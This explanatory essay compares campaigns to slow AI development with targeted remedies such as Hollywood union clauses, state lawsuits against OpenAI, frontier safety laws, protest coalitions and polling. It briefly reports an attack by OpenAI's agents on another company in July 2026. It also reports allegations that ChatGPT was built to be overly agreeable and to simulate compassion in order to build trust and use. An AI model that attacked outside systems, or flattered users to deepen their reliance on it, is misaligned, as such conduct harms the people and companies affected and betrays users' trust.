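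Synthetic performers were the hardest subject, partly because of the publicity around Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Observers expected the union to demand that producers pay an actor's wage into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, an idea known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax". The studios would not consider it, but they agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these rules, the union can seek damages larger than the wage an actor would have earned.

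The contract does not define "significant additional value", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* pointed out. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects that vagueness to deter studios, because an arbitrator might rule against them. He also expects each case to take about a month, which would be inconvenient for productions with a shooting schedule. He told AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026) that the rule was not quite a prohibition but "a very strong disincentive". How strong it is won't be known until a studio tests it. The members seemed satisfied with the contract, which 91.42% of voters approved, according to the union's magazine, SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026).

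The clauses have survived better than the jobs. Production jobs in Los Angeles fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. AI is probably not the main cause. Snow also mentions studio mergers and the loss of viewers to TikTok and YouTube. The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether the clauses work, but it shows how narrow they are. A studio that may not replace a writer with software can still cut her job when it makes fewer programmes. Film crews also have less protection than actors, because a set builder or an editor has no likeness to license.

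Crabtree-Ireland has called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective" way to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The writers got their rules within a year of ChatGPT's release, well before any American legislature passed a comparable law. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* reports that film directors have since won similar terms and an employer-funded training programme. But about nine in ten American workers do not belong to a union, and few union members could shut down an industry with a national audience.

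### Children and chatbots

Teenagers have no union, so state attorneys general have taken up their case. The harm and the company that runs the chatbot are easy to identify, but it is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide, because the person who died may have had many other troubles.

The states have partly avoided this problem by using consumer-protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of failing to disclose risks it knew about. A state can try to prove that deception without settling what caused each death.

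The campaign by attorneys general grew more forceful over about a year. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand better safeguards and testing (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Kentucky then sued the maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called this the first state action against an AI chatbot.

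In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. In its complaint, the state blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, getting children addicted, humiliating professionals and weakening users' critical thinking, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said that several states had subpoenaed it while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

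Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They want court-ordered changes to the product, penalties and damages. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which contrasted the group with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

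Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its makers can show that it shares human values. This is a demand to slow AI development, made in a consumer-protection lawsuit. A judge could order parental controls without restricting AI development, and that seems the likelier result because the complaint is about what OpenAI told its customers.

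OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida sued the company. The timing suggests that the suit contributed, though OpenAI was also facing dozens of private lawsuits and might have introduced it anyway. The company says it wants rules that apply to the whole industry. That position is convenient for a defendant, but it is also a fair criticism of lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors and teenagers can easily switch chatbots.

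The states suing OpenAI hope to repeat what they did to Meta over social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) described an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, while Newsroom America reported $942 million, perhaps for a different case. Even the smaller sum would get a company's attention. But the states sued Meta in 2023, long after a generation of children had grown up using its products.

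Legislation can cover every company at once. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, the kind that people talk to as friends. The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are children that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. People harmed by a violation can sue.

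On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The two bills show a trade-off in choosing a remedy. A reminder every three hours is easy for an inspector to verify, but a lonely teenager can easily dismiss it. AB 1064 targeted the harm itself, but companies would have found it much harder to know in advance whether they had complied.

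### Safety and transparency laws

The same choice is harder for people worried about catastrophes, because the events they want to prevent have not happened yet and there are no victims to bring to court. Their main successes have been state laws that require frontier developers to explain their safety practices.

The first attempt was SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, the next year. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety laws, co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

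Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not punish employees who report such risks. The company writes the framework itself, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The published framework still gives employees and journalists a definite standard to compare the company's conduct with, which they did not have before.

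Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the version the legislature first passed. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a far smaller share.

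Illinois went further on enforcement with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which start in 2028, matter because a published framework is only a company's description of itself, and an auditor with access to internal records might find it wrong.

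A company could obey all three laws and still build more capable models as fast as it can. The laws would have done little to prevent the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because companies report an incident only after it happens. Supporters can reply that officials need to know what is happening inside these companies before they can write stricter laws. That seems right, but it means the laws' value depends mainly on what legislators do next.

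### Rules for building AI and rules for using it

Transparency laws mostly concern how companies develop AI. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argued that policymakers should also regulate deployment, or how employers, schools and governments use AI. Safety tests and risk assessments don't settle who benefits from the technology or who decides where it is used. For example, an employer could use a model that passed all its developer's tests to monitor warehouse workers constantly.

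Brookings wanted clear rules on where and how employers may monitor workers, and where AI may replace human decision-makers or creative workers. It also wanted strong protection for people in the industries that AI disrupts most. It compared such rules to zoning laws and environmental impact assessments, which control where a technology goes but not whether engineers may improve it.

Hollywood's union contracts are rules against particular outcomes, and they work because the harm happens in a workplace that the unions can see. They do little about a model that its developer uses only internally. Since rules on development do nothing for warehouse workers, people who care about both problems have to campaign for both kinds of rules.

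The AI Now Institute objects to judging AI one use at a time. In its report *Artificial Power*, it argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. A campaign that wins a better chatbot for teenagers may leave that power untouched, or increase it if parents trust the company more as a result. This is a reasonable criticism of small remedies but a weak argument for slowing development, because a company that develops AI slowly can still be a monopoly.

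### Thirty-three aims at once

Campaigners can address the narrowness of single campaigns by combining many aims. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, contains 33 aims under five headings: human control, concentrated power, the human experience, individual liberty and corporate accountability. A coalition drafted it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama.

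Some of the aims are much closer to being rules than others. One would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, as drug companies test medicines. Another would create criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children. Both are specific enough for a legislator to start drafting now. Others, such as the aim that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly", do not specify a remedy or who would have to provide it. The list also includes a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold, so not all of its signatories are pursuing only particular outcomes.

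The AFL-CIO's technology institute supported only the "spirit" of these principles and added eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. The institute does not ask for slower development in any of the eight, though it also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

Each group can see its own cause next to everyone else's in a list like this, but the list doesn't set out which aim to pursue first or what to give up for it. The writers' guild had to make such a choice in 2026, when it put health insurance ahead of payment for AI training.

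### The case for separate remedies

The main advantage of a specific remedy is that people can tell whether they have won it. An actor, for example, can check whether her contract requires her consent. To tell whether they have slowed AI development, campaigners have to estimate how fast it would otherwise have gone, and the companies will dispute the estimate.

Specific remedies are also easier to win because they require the other side to give up less. The studios could accept rules on replicas and still use AI for many other things. For example, Netflix bought Ben Affleck's AI company, which repairs missing shots and inconsistent lighting, according to Snow. A demand to give up AI altogether would have threatened those uses too, and the strike would probably have lasted much longer.

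Campaigns against particular outcomes also let the public keep AI's benefits. If superintelligence could cure the diseases that Bostrom hopes it will, a rule about how chatbots talk to 14-year-olds would not delay the cures. Addressing each harm separately therefore suits anyone who thinks AI is mostly good but has a few terrible uses.

One of the main replies from decelerationists is that a list of outcomes to prevent leaves out harms nobody has thought of. Broad aims can cover some of these, since "humanity must remain in control" would apply to almost any disaster involving a rogue AI, but a judge would struggle to apply that sentence. A more precise rule is easier to enforce but misses more harms.

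They also say each win is partial. The Hollywood clauses protect a few trades in one industry, a judgment against OpenAI would bind only that company, and the RAISE Act exempts developers below its revenue threshold. A campaigner could win many such victories over a career and still leave most people uncovered.

Lastly, rules lag behind the models. The actors' new contract dates from 2026 and runs until the middle of 2030, so the studios and the union will be arguing over the same text for four years. If AI's capabilities keep doubling every seven months, as O'Neill and colleagues estimate, they will double almost seven times in that period, which is more than a hundredfold increase.

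Careful drafting can reduce this problem. Actors had to fix their protection against replicas because the earlier text left it unclear whether copies made without a scan were covered. A rule requiring consent for any recognisable copy, however the producer made it, would stay effective for much longer. SAG-AFTRA had already taken this approach in 2023 when it defined generative AI to include similar technologies "however named". Good drafting helps less where a court has to act after the harm. Attorneys general can sue over a dangerous chatbot and get it changed, but a lawsuit would not be possible after human extinction.

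### Comparing the two strategies with arithmetic

A rough calculation shows when each strategy does more good. Give each harm a weight for how bad it is. The expected value of campaigning for a slowdown is then:

chance of winning × share by which a slowdown cuts every harm × total weight of the harms

The expected benefit of a targeted rule is the chance that campaigners win it, multiplied by how much it would reduce the harm it targets and by the weight given to that harm. The total for a set of rules is the sum of these results. All the numbers below are illustrative.

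Suppose there are three harms, each with a weight of 1. A campaign for a slowdown has a 10% chance of success and would cut each harm by 30%, so its expected value is 0.10 × 0.30 × 3 = 0.09. A campaign for a rule against one of the harms has a 40% chance of success and would halve that harm, so its expected value is 0.40 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.20, more than twice as much.

Now suppose one of the harms has a weight of 20, perhaps because it is the loss of human control, and no workable rule exists for it. The total weight is 22, so the slowdown is worth 0.10 × 0.30 × 22 = 0.66. Rules against the other two harms are worth 0.20 each, or 0.40 together.

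| Harms | Value of seeking a slowdown | Value of seeking targeted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three of weight 1, with a rule for one | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Three of weight 1, with a rule for each | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| One of weight 20 with no workable rule, and two of weight 1 with a rule for each | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The result depends mostly on how bad the worst harm is and on whether any rule could reduce it. With the other numbers unchanged, the slowdown scores higher once the worst harm's weight exceeds about 11. But a rule with even a 13% chance of cutting that harm by a tenth would add 0.26 to the value of targeted rules, and the two strategies would tie. Decelerationists therefore need to show that rules such as audits and incident reports would do almost nothing against the worst harm, not just that they are inadequate.

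The chance of winning matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. If the slowdown's chance were 5% instead of 10%, its value in the last row would fall to 0.33, below that of the rules. The assumption that a slowdown cuts every harm equally matters less here. A slower pace might do nothing about existing chatbots, for example, but even if it reduced neither of the two smaller harms, its value would still be 0.60.

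The calculation also leaves out the benefits that a slowdown would delay. If a successful slowdown delayed benefits with a weight of 2.6, its advantage in the last row would disappear. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon would give those benefits a weight far above 2.6, while someone who expects mostly slop would give them a weight near zero.

Campaigners can pursue both strategies. In the last row, doing so is worth about 1.05 if the two campaigns neither help nor hinder each other. That is slightly less than the sum of 0.66 and 0.40, because the rules would already prevent some of the harm that a slowdown could prevent. The total would be lower if a group had to split its money and volunteers between the two campaigns, or if its call for a slowdown made legislators less willing to pass the rules.

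## How a demand gathers support

People can back the same demand for different reasons. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, who studied how social movements win followers, distinguished between naming a problem (diagnostic framing) and naming a remedy (prognostic framing). Someone who fears extinction and an illustrator whose drawings a company has copied have different diagnoses, but both can support slowing AI development as the remedy.

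Campaigns against particular outcomes tend to start from an agreed problem and then argue about the remedy. Supporters of California's two chatbot bills all thought chatbots could harm children, but one bill proposed a reminder every three hours and the other a ban. Decelerationists start with an agreed remedy and can recruit anybody with a complaint about AI, but they then have to hold together people who disagree about what is wrong with it.

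### The London march

PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google on 28 February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people took part at its peak, and that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) mentions "thousands", but the organisers claimed only "more than 300". Even that was far more than the few dozen who attended PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

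The groups wanted different things. PauseAI was campaigning for its treaty and Pull the Plug against harm from existing products, while Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies on any subject. Mad Youth Organise was calling for a tax on big technology companies, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*. The march's demand, according to PauseAI's press release (2026), was more modest than any of these. It called on the chief executives of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, so the marchers were asking his rivals to say the same.

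Outside Google DeepMind, PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they disagreed about a lot but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". He thought people should listen when so many different perspectives lead to one answer. This is a good argument if each perspective does lead there, but people who wanted to slow AI were the most likely to come to a march about slowing it, and some of those present had other remedies in mind. A musician called Andy told Transformer that he would like a licensing scheme that allowed only legitimate uses of AI. Such a scheme would regulate how AI is used, and companies could keep improving their models under it.

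The other marchers came for many different reasons. Three authors and illustrators of picture books were angry that AI companies had scraped their work, and one of them had spent six hours making a flag about it. Many people mentioned data centres and water. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech about corporate power that barely mentioned AI.

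Some marchers disliked this variety. One, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, complained afterwards that most of the speeches were generic left-wing attacks on big tech and had drowned out the few references to extinction. This marcher was willing to protest with PauseAI again, but probably not alongside a partner with such different views. Another marcher, who had heard the same speeches, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, objecting that "doomer" speeches made AI sound more powerful than it is and calling this the worst possible basis for a popular front.

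PauseAI's British branch was happier with the march. Its review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, called it a great success of coalition building and listed coverage in The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. The march clearly worked as publicity, but the coalition may not have grown. PauseAI's London march that November was no bigger, although OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in the meantime, and Pull the Plug called a separate march for December.

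### One demand or a list

The calls to march in Paris and San Francisco on 14 November 2026 framed the demand differently. The Paris organisers asked only that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree to stop the AI arms race, in a call published in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. The two presidents were due to meet in China a few days later, and the route ran from the American embassy past the Chinese one to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stop the AI Race and PauseAI's French branch were among the organisers, and other marches were to take place the same day in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The San Francisco call combined the demand for a halt with others about schools, jobs and weapons.

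A single demand makes it obvious who has to act and whether they have done so. But it is hard to win people over to it, because a teacher worried about chatbots in her classroom has to accept that a treaty between two presidents is the way to help her. A list of demands can include one about her classroom, but politicians can choose the easiest item on it. If Congress passed a law about AI in schools, some supporters would have what they wanted, but the race to develop AI would continue as before.

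The much larger Edinburgh march against data centres took place on the same day. Those marchers had a local problem with a local remedy, and many already belonged to organised groups. Those groups probably contributed more to the turnout than the wording of any national demand.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Signing a letter takes much less effort than marching, so a signature can be an even poorer guide to what someone wants. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed.

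The two MIT students emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions (26%) and interviewed 21 signatories. The sample is small and, as the students admitted, biased, so it can't show what AI experts in general thought. It does show how much people who sign the same letter can disagree.

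Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

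The signatories mainly wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to reach regulators or the public, while Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious. The harms they worried about included convincing falsehoods, scams with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, unemployment and the treatment of badly paid content moderators. Very few mentioned the environment, which became one of the main complaints at the London march three years later.

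They also disagreed about what should happen next, though their signatures counted equally as support for a pause. James Koppel, a software specialist who feared extinction, thought that nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance of its wiping out humanity. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work, but asked for outsiders to be able to inspect how companies train their models. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by reward), wanted strong rules for industry that did not restrict research.

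The signatories disagreed about what the problem was, which Snow and Benford call the diagnosis, and quite a few also rejected the proposed solution, or prognosis. According to Struckman and Kupiec, they shared a belief that companies were developing AI too quickly and carelessly. The letter publicized that belief effectively. But a politician who took it as a promise to support an actual halt would have been misled, since some signatories would have opposed the halt once it affected their own laboratories. The letter may even have attracted more signatures because so few people expected it to succeed.

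### The dispute over broad coalitions

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to join forces with people who have other complaints about AI. Those in favour mostly argue that they are too weak to succeed alone. Alex McCoy, who recruits on the left for the campaign group Humans First, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people concerned about AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence without allies. He expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He would also put the people most affected by AI at the centre of the movement, because they will fight hardest.

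John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads", appealing to parents, office workers and people with a data centre behind the local school. According to the essay, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, an organisation that studies public attitudes to AI. If that is right, extinction campaigners would risk little public support by sharing a platform with people who have other concerns about AI, and could gain many supporters. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men in Seismic's research, but the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 were mostly men.

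Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a badly run popular movement could damage what he sees as the safety community's main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's rather vague support for regulation. He also fears that demands that attract many supporters, such as data-centre moratoriums, will displace measures against extinction from whatever law finally passes. Sherman's career offers some support for the worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, when recordings surfaced in which he said that burning down AI laboratories would be the proper reaction to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language.

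Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the technology to overwhelm such an alliance. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the two sides already struggle to agree about data centres' water use. A campaigner worried about extinction who thinks the water problem is exaggerated can either correct an ally in public or keep quiet about a claim they believe is false.

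Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, has tried to get the benefits of an alliance without merging the two causes. Before the London march, he kept PauseAI's branding, sign-up page and demands separate from Pull the Plug's. He found that most people in AI safety liked the idea of a coalition until they had to work with groups that did not emphasise extinction.

One critic replied to Miller with an objection more serious than the quality of the speeches. The critic argued that preventing superintelligence would take drastic policies, such as a treaty with China or a ban on private ownership of more than a few advanced chips, and that politicians will not adopt them without understanding why they are necessary. In the critic's view, supporters who joined because of concerns about water or copyright can't explain that to politicians. The critic would have felt differently about a modest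 policy that was already drafted and only needed votes.

The more demanding a remedy is, the more its supporters seem to need to agree about the problem. A county can pass a data-centre moratorium in a single evening with the votes of people who agree about nothing else. A treaty would have to last for years, and its supporters would have to keep wanting it even after their original grievances had been resolved.

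A pause could quickly lose support even if no company slows its frontier work. Suppose that 100 people support a pause, 40 because they worry about data centres, 30 about jobs, 20 about children and 10 about extinction. If a government then offers remedies for the first three problems, and each remedy satisfies half the people it is meant for, the pause loses 45 supporters and keeps 55. An outcome-based campaigner would call this a success, since 45 people got what they wanted.

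Coalitions can partly protect themselves by choosing members who support the same remedy. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says the group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. Similarly, *You should come to the AI protest*, a post addressed to effective altruists, warned readers that they would meet people who cared about water or never used AI, but said the protest itself was for a conditional pause, one that begins or ends only when a stated condition holds.

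Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, points to the climate movement as a model. Its groups use very different tactics, from blocking roads to buying shares in energy companies, but they stay united because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She is unsure whether critics of AI could find a similar shared goal, and suggests they start by meeting regularly.

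Slower development is probably the best candidate for such a goal. But the comparison with climate is imperfect, because cutting carbon emissions anywhere helps with the problem everyone else is working on, whereas a contract that protects screenwriters does nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control. Climate also became a polarised issue between the American parties, and De Simone says that campaigners must avoid the same polarisation "at all costs". That may be difficult if the most enthusiastic new members come from one side.

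### What the polls measure

Both strategies seem to have majority support in polls. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

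A decelerationist can quote the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, and an outcome-based campaigner can quote the 8 in 10 who want the government to prioritise human control. At least 44% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 144%. At least 16% want the government to prioritise human control but don't think AI is developing too fast. An outcome-based campaign can appeal to those people immediately, while a decelerationist would first have to change their minds about the pace.

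The outcomes also had more even support across the parties. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping humans in control and protecting workers. Majorities in both parties thought AI was moving too fast, but the share was much higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). A candidate who needs votes from both parties would therefore do better to talk about control and jobs than about pace.

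Neither result reveals much about support for a pause. People who choose "too fast" may want companies to slow down or Congress to act faster. The questions about priorities also don't distinguish between remedies, since a pause and a mandatory off switch are both attempts to keep AI under human control.

Opinion about the pace of AI development also seems to have changed very little during 2026, at least in the two polls that asked similar questions. The earlier poll, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), is from February.

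| View of AI's pace | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | no figure reported |

Between these polls, OpenAI's agents attacked another company and several industry leaders called for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was moving too fast rose by one point, well within the margin of error. This doesn't show that those events had no effect, because the answers are not quite comparable. In Pew's poll, 16% were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the later poll chose one of the three views. Among those who gave a view in Pew's poll, 75% thought AI was moving too fast. People who are unsure may well choose "about right" when they have to pick a view.

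CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a poll from the same month, in which Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were also hopeful about scientific advances. This is better evidence of support for slowing AI than the AP-NORC result, because it concerns what should happen to development. It is discouraging for those who want to end development altogether, but a ban on superintelligence might get more support because it would leave ordinary AI alone.

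Wording can make a large difference to how much support a demand gets. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters surveyed preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would admit to wanting less care. Choosing the careful option also doesn't require supporting a slowdown, since the head of any AI company could choose it and still release the next model on schedule.

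### How much people care

Majority support for slowing AI is of limited use to a movement if the supporters never act on it. The 64% in the AP-NORC poll would be more than 150 million American adults, but AI protests attract hundreds of people, or occasionally thousands. The pollsters asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, without making people choose between those goals and cheaper groceries or better health care. Even someone who seldom thinks about AI could therefore call human control "extremely important".

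Opposition to data centres may be a better sign of strong feeling. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Nearly two-thirds of those opponents, or 31% of all respondents, were strongly opposed, which fits the large crowd in Edinburgh.

Politicians have some room to win these people over. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while the Democrats and Republicans each had the trust of fewer than a quarter. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with Annenberg, thinks either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach. That gives campaigners a reason to offer politicians a specific policy soon, before party loyalty determines people's views.

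People also need to believe that they can do something. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He was worried about his job, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A warning about superintelligence would not help Theusch much, because he is already worried. A union demanding a contract clause or a local candidate proposing a bill might. Sherman has also come to think that campaigners need to persuade people that they can make a difference more than they need to persuade them that superintelligence is bad.

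### Which messages work

Critics of the extinction campaigns have long said that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in an experiment published in PNAS in 2025. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who saw material about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. The distraction that critics describe therefore does not seem to occur among the general public.

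Governments and funders might still behave differently than individuals do. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a minister can find parliamentary time for two bills. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the same review also cites, argue that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented, a possibility that an experiment on individuals cannot rule out.

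Messages about extinction may be harmless but still ineffective. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, which the European think tank CFG wrote with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most promising themes. It suggests that extinction does badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Seismic also ran the poll in which extinction came last, so the two results are not fully independent.

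CFG and its partners hope that people who mobilise over everyday concerns will make AI a bigger political issue, and that this will create demand for deeper reforms. The message test supports the first hope better than the second. A mother who joins a campaign because of her son's chatbot may go on to support a treaty on superintelligence, or she may stop campaigning when the company adds parental controls. Hoes and Gilardi found that fear of extinction does not reduce other concerns, but this does not show that people with those concerns will come to fear extinction.

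Weapons may connect the two kinds of worry more naturally. Social Change Lab found in 2026 that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. Such weapons already exist, and an armed machine that chooses its own targets is also a clear example of losing control. Yet the London march took place during a week of headlines about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about the dispute had not been following it, so an issue that alarms people in a survey may not be what brings them to a march.

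Support also depends on who delivers the message. In the summer of 2026, the polling firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence as they hear it. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the July attack by OpenAI's agents became public, which gave people a reason to worry that did not depend on trusting a billionaire. The firm then rewrote its messages.

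In the same tests, people supported all six policies that Engagious presented, including one that gave citizens a say over data centres, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. So campaigners may be able to win support for a remedy without first persuading people of their diagnosis, much as Snow and Benford's distinction would suggest. But people approve of a policy more easily when nobody argues against it, as in these tests, and real opponents would mention the costs.

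Most of these studies compare reasons for worrying about AI, so they don't show whether "slow down" gathers more support than a demand for a specific rule. A researcher could test this by keeping the harm the same and changing only the remedy. Everyone would read the same paragraph about lost jobs. The researcher would then ask half of them to support a pause and the other half to support a law against replacing workers with AI. The researcher could count how many people in each group wrote to their representatives, and count again after both groups had heard the industry's reply.

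Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If 1,063 people were split into two equal groups and about half of each group supported the demand it was shown, a difference of up to 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Reducing that to 3 points would take about four times as many people. Campaigners should therefore be wary of small differences between messages, especially when a study divides its sample among many messages.

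### Is it honest to test messages?

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He describes a large study by a British group in which warnings about extinction largely failed, warnings about warfare and the environment did better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He expects many more messages on these subjects as a result.

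He fears that exaggerated claims will lead to bad laws, as he believes happened with nuclear power. He says that oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy for years, and that air pollution from the fuels used instead caused millions of premature deaths. He thinks the public already has a far worse impression of data centres' environmental impact than the facts justify.

One reply is that a message can be tested and still be true. Ng calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and says that job losses and children's welfare deserve serious attention. A campaigner with five sincere concerns about AI has to start with one of them, and can reasonably choose the one that listeners care about. The industry also spends heavily on persuasion. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. The public would not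 necessarily be better informed if only one side studied its audience.

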